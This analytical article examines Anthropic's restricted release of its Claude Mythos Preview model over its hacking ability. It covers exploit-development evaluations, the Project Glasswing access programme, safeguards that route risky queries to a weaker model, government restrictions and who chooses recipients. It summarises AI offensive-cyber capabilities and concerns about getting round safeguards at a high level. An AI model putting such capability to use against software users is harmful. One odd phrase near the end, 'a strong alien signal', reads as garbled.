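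Anthropic's rewritten scaling policy also took effect on 24 February. Its thresholds covered chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned models, and automated research, but not hacking. Carlini's tests began after staff had access, so the company had probably finalized the policy before it knew how well the model could hack. It could still have included a hacking threshold, because OpenAI already had one. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had first rated a model "high" on its hacking scale earlier in February.

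| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 24-hour review before wide internal use | Decided at the time |
| Tests against the scaling policy's thresholds | Written rule |
| Published update to the company's risk analysis | Written rule |
| Reports of flaws to the makers of the software | Anthropic's disclosure principles |
| Briefings for government officials | Decided at the time |
| No general release | Decided at the time |
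| Choice of organisations to receive the model | Decided at the time |

Anthropic states in a footnote that its decision not to make the model generally available "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy mainly affected what the company published. Because the model was significantly more capable than its predecessors, Anthropic had to explain how the model changed the existing risk analysis, which it did in the system card and the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026).

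### Who knew before the announcement

The public learned of the model by accident on 26 March, 12 days before Anthropic planned to announce it. Two security researchers found a draft announcement among nearly 3,000 unpublished files that the company had left open on the internet. The draft already contained the plan to give defenders a head start, so the restriction was not a response to the publicity. But Anthropic also wrote in the draft that the model was expensive to run and not ready for general release, so danger may not have been its only reason for going slowly.

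Three days later, according to Claw Times, Axios reported that Anthropic was privately warning senior officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks "much more likely" in 2026. Anthropic briefed officials across the US government on the model's full abilities before the limited release, the Miami Herald reports. About a week before that release, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed AI safety by phone with the heads of leading technology companies (heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*).

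Anthropic announced the programme on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company named 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and a public report within 90 days.

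### How Anthropic measured the ability

Anthropic's existing tests had become too easy to measure the limits of Mythos Preview's hacking ability. The model solved all 35 of the puzzles that Anthropic used from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, in all ten attempts at each.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test. The researchers gave the model flaws that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in the Firefox 147 browser, and asked it to turn them into working attacks. Opus 4.6 had managed this twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did it 181 times and gained partial control another 29 times. According to the system card, the test consisted of 250 attempts, so the success rate was about 72%.

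That is a very large improvement, but the conditions were favourable. Mozilla had already fixed the flaws in the next version of Firefox, and the test left out some of the browser's defences. Nearly every success also relied on the same two flaws, so the 181 successes show reliability more than versatility. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than its predecessors. It could use four different flaws, whereas Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably.

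In another test, each model made one attempt from each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source software. Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully updated programs, and the two older models took control of none.

Carlini and colleagues had not explicitly trained the model for hacking, and they attribute its ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Only a month earlier, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues later wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026) that the new model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks was a primary reason for restricting its release.

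### What outsiders could check

Anthropic let several outside groups test the model. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the British government's AI Security Institute reports that the model was a step up from earlier ones in a field that was already improving rapidly. But the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems, according to Quinn. The system card reports that Mythos Preview completed an outside tester's simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert over ten hours and which no other frontier model had completed. Anthropic concludes from such tests only that the model can attack small networks with weak security.

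Claims about real software were harder to check. Anthropic had found thousands of apparently serious flaws, but the makers of the software had fully repaired fewer than 1% of them by 7 April, and describing the rest would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues instead published hashes of some of the documents about these flaws. A hash is a short string that a standard formula calculates from a file, and nobody can practically construct a different file with the same hash. Anthropic promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Anyone can then recalculate the hash and confirm that the company already had that exact text in April. A matching hash does not show that the flaw is serious, or that the model found it without help.

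Anthropic hired security contractors to review 198 of the model's reports, and their severity ratings exactly matched the model's in 89% of cases. Carlini and colleagues estimate from this that the model has found over a thousand more critical flaws. But Anthropic sends reviewers the most severe-looking flaws first, so the 198 may not be typical of the rest.

The evidence was thinnest for the scaling policy's threshold for automated research. Anthropic's index of its models' overall ability had recently been rising between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on the date the company used to divide the two periods. Anthropic interviewed the researchers responsible, attributed the gains to human work, and judged that the model had not crossed the threshold. It was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model, and said the interviews were the evidence it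 could least substantiate publicly. External reviewers received more detail, but everyone else had to rely on the company's account.

Some people suspected Anthropic of hype. Marcus quotes one in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* who complained that the company was praising a powerful model while telling people "you can't evaluate it yourself". OpenAI had set a precedent in 2019 by calling its GPT-2 model too dangerous to release. The Decoder points out that Anthropic, unlike OpenAI then, had concrete findings to support its decision.

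### Epoch AI's review

By June there was enough public evidence for a better answer. The research group Epoch AI, which had also tested the model before its release, combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a single index in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The index put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5.

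Those intervals overlap, so the lead over the trend is more certain than the lead over OpenAI. According to Epoch AI, some people had thought the two models equal because several early comparisons used a weaker version of Mythos Preview than the one the partners received, and because both models scored close to the maximum on many of the tests. Newer, harder benchmarks showed large gaps between them.

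These benchmarks mostly measure how well a model exploits flaws. Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was a large practical advance in finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was paying for a lot of searching at the time, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

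Epoch AI also cites the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data. They had reportedly used several AI tools before Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. This is weak evidence, because testing two tools on a program with few flaws left doesn't show which is better at finding them.

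A fair comparison would give an old and a new model the same software and the same budget. Anthropic's test with 7,000 starting points comes closest. Mythos Preview caused 595 of the milder crashes, more than twice the roughly 250 to 275 that each older model caused in the same number of runs. But it was more expensive to run, so it might not have caused twice as many on the same budget. Epoch AI thinks the model's real advantage in this area is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws matter. That could still be valuable, since people have to check whatever a model reports.

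### From Project Glasswing to Fable 5

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing's original 50 or so, which had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026)). A week later, only nine weeks after the first announcement, it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. When a user asks Fable 5 about certain subjects in cybersecurity or biology, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. An Anthropic manager told Fortune that the company was releasing Fable 5 because it had become more confident in its safeguards. Project Glasswing members received Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

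Switching models reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. On one benchmark of complete hacking tasks that Epoch AI cites, Mythos 5 scored 36.7%, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Opus 4.8 16.6%. By that measure, a user switched from Mythos 5 to Opus 4.8 loses a little over half of the hacking ability, not counting any safeguards on Opus 4.8 itself. The switch also works only if the software recognises the request as dangerous.

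The US government feared that people could get around the safeguards. On 12 June, three days after the release, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either model (Kahn (2026), *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, and Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for everyone. Two weeks later the department cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune, and on 30 June it lifted the restrictions. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) said it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the department. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan (2026), *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

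Selective access then became routine. In October Anthropic set up three levels of access for security professionals and moved the Project Glasswing members into one of them. On 9 November it released another single model in two forms, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

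### How much time a restriction buys

A restriction helps defenders only until attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. If other developers had kept to Epoch AI's trend, they would have matched Mythos Preview about seven months after its announcement, in early November 2026 (90% interval: July 2026 to May 2027). A developer that stayed three months ahead of the trend, as OpenAI was with GPT-5.5, would have matched it in about August. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and placed it at its "critical" level for hacking. That level is not a measurement on Epoch AI's index, but the release date is consistent with the August estimate.

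A seven-month lead leaves little time to repair software. A flaw that Anthropic reported on 7 April could stay confidential for 135 days, until 20 August, leaving users about 11 weeks to install the repair before the lead ended in early November. With a lead of only three months, rivals would have caught up before the 135 days were over. There was even less time to repair flaws that the partners found later.

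If Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April, attackers would have received it on the same day as the people who had to repair the software, so even a short head start is better than none. The Bloomberg Government editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026) praised the company for following a "public-spirited process".

However, a small group of unauthorised users had been using the model since the day of the announcement, according to a Bloomberg report that Hart cites in *Anthropic's Mythos breach was humiliating*. Better security could have enforced the restriction, but it could not keep a strong alien signal secret.

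### Who should choose the recipients

The other main objection is that a private company decided whom to protect first. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes Project Glasswing as a programme "that limits Mythos to a few major technology companies". That is a little unfair, because the programme also included 40 or more other organisations. Starting with large companies also made sense, because a repair to Windows or Linux protects many people who will never have access to the model.

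This reasoning does not cover everyone. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect banks and power plants, still had no access two weeks after the announcement, although some other agencies were using the model. An unnamed Anthropic official said the company had briefed the agency (TechYes), but a briefing does not let anyone search for flaws. The agency did not get access until June. Defense One (2026) calls Anthropic's distribution of the model a "non-public process", so organisations that Anthropic left out could not see which criteria they had failed to meet.

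Anthropic also had a commercial interest in which organisations it chose, because once the free credits ran out, members would pay $25 for every million tokens they sent to the model and $125 for every million it produced. Anthropic may have chosen well, but outsiders could not tell whether it had picked the organisations that most needed protection or the ones most likely to become good customers.

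Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually be the best place for such work. Letting a government alone choose would not solve the problem, since the Commerce Department's decisions in June were no easier to check than Anthropic's in April. An independent body could publish its criteria for access and give outside researchers the model on the same day as the first partners. It would have to exist before the next surprise, because only six weeks passed between Anthropic giving its staff the model and announcing who else would get it.
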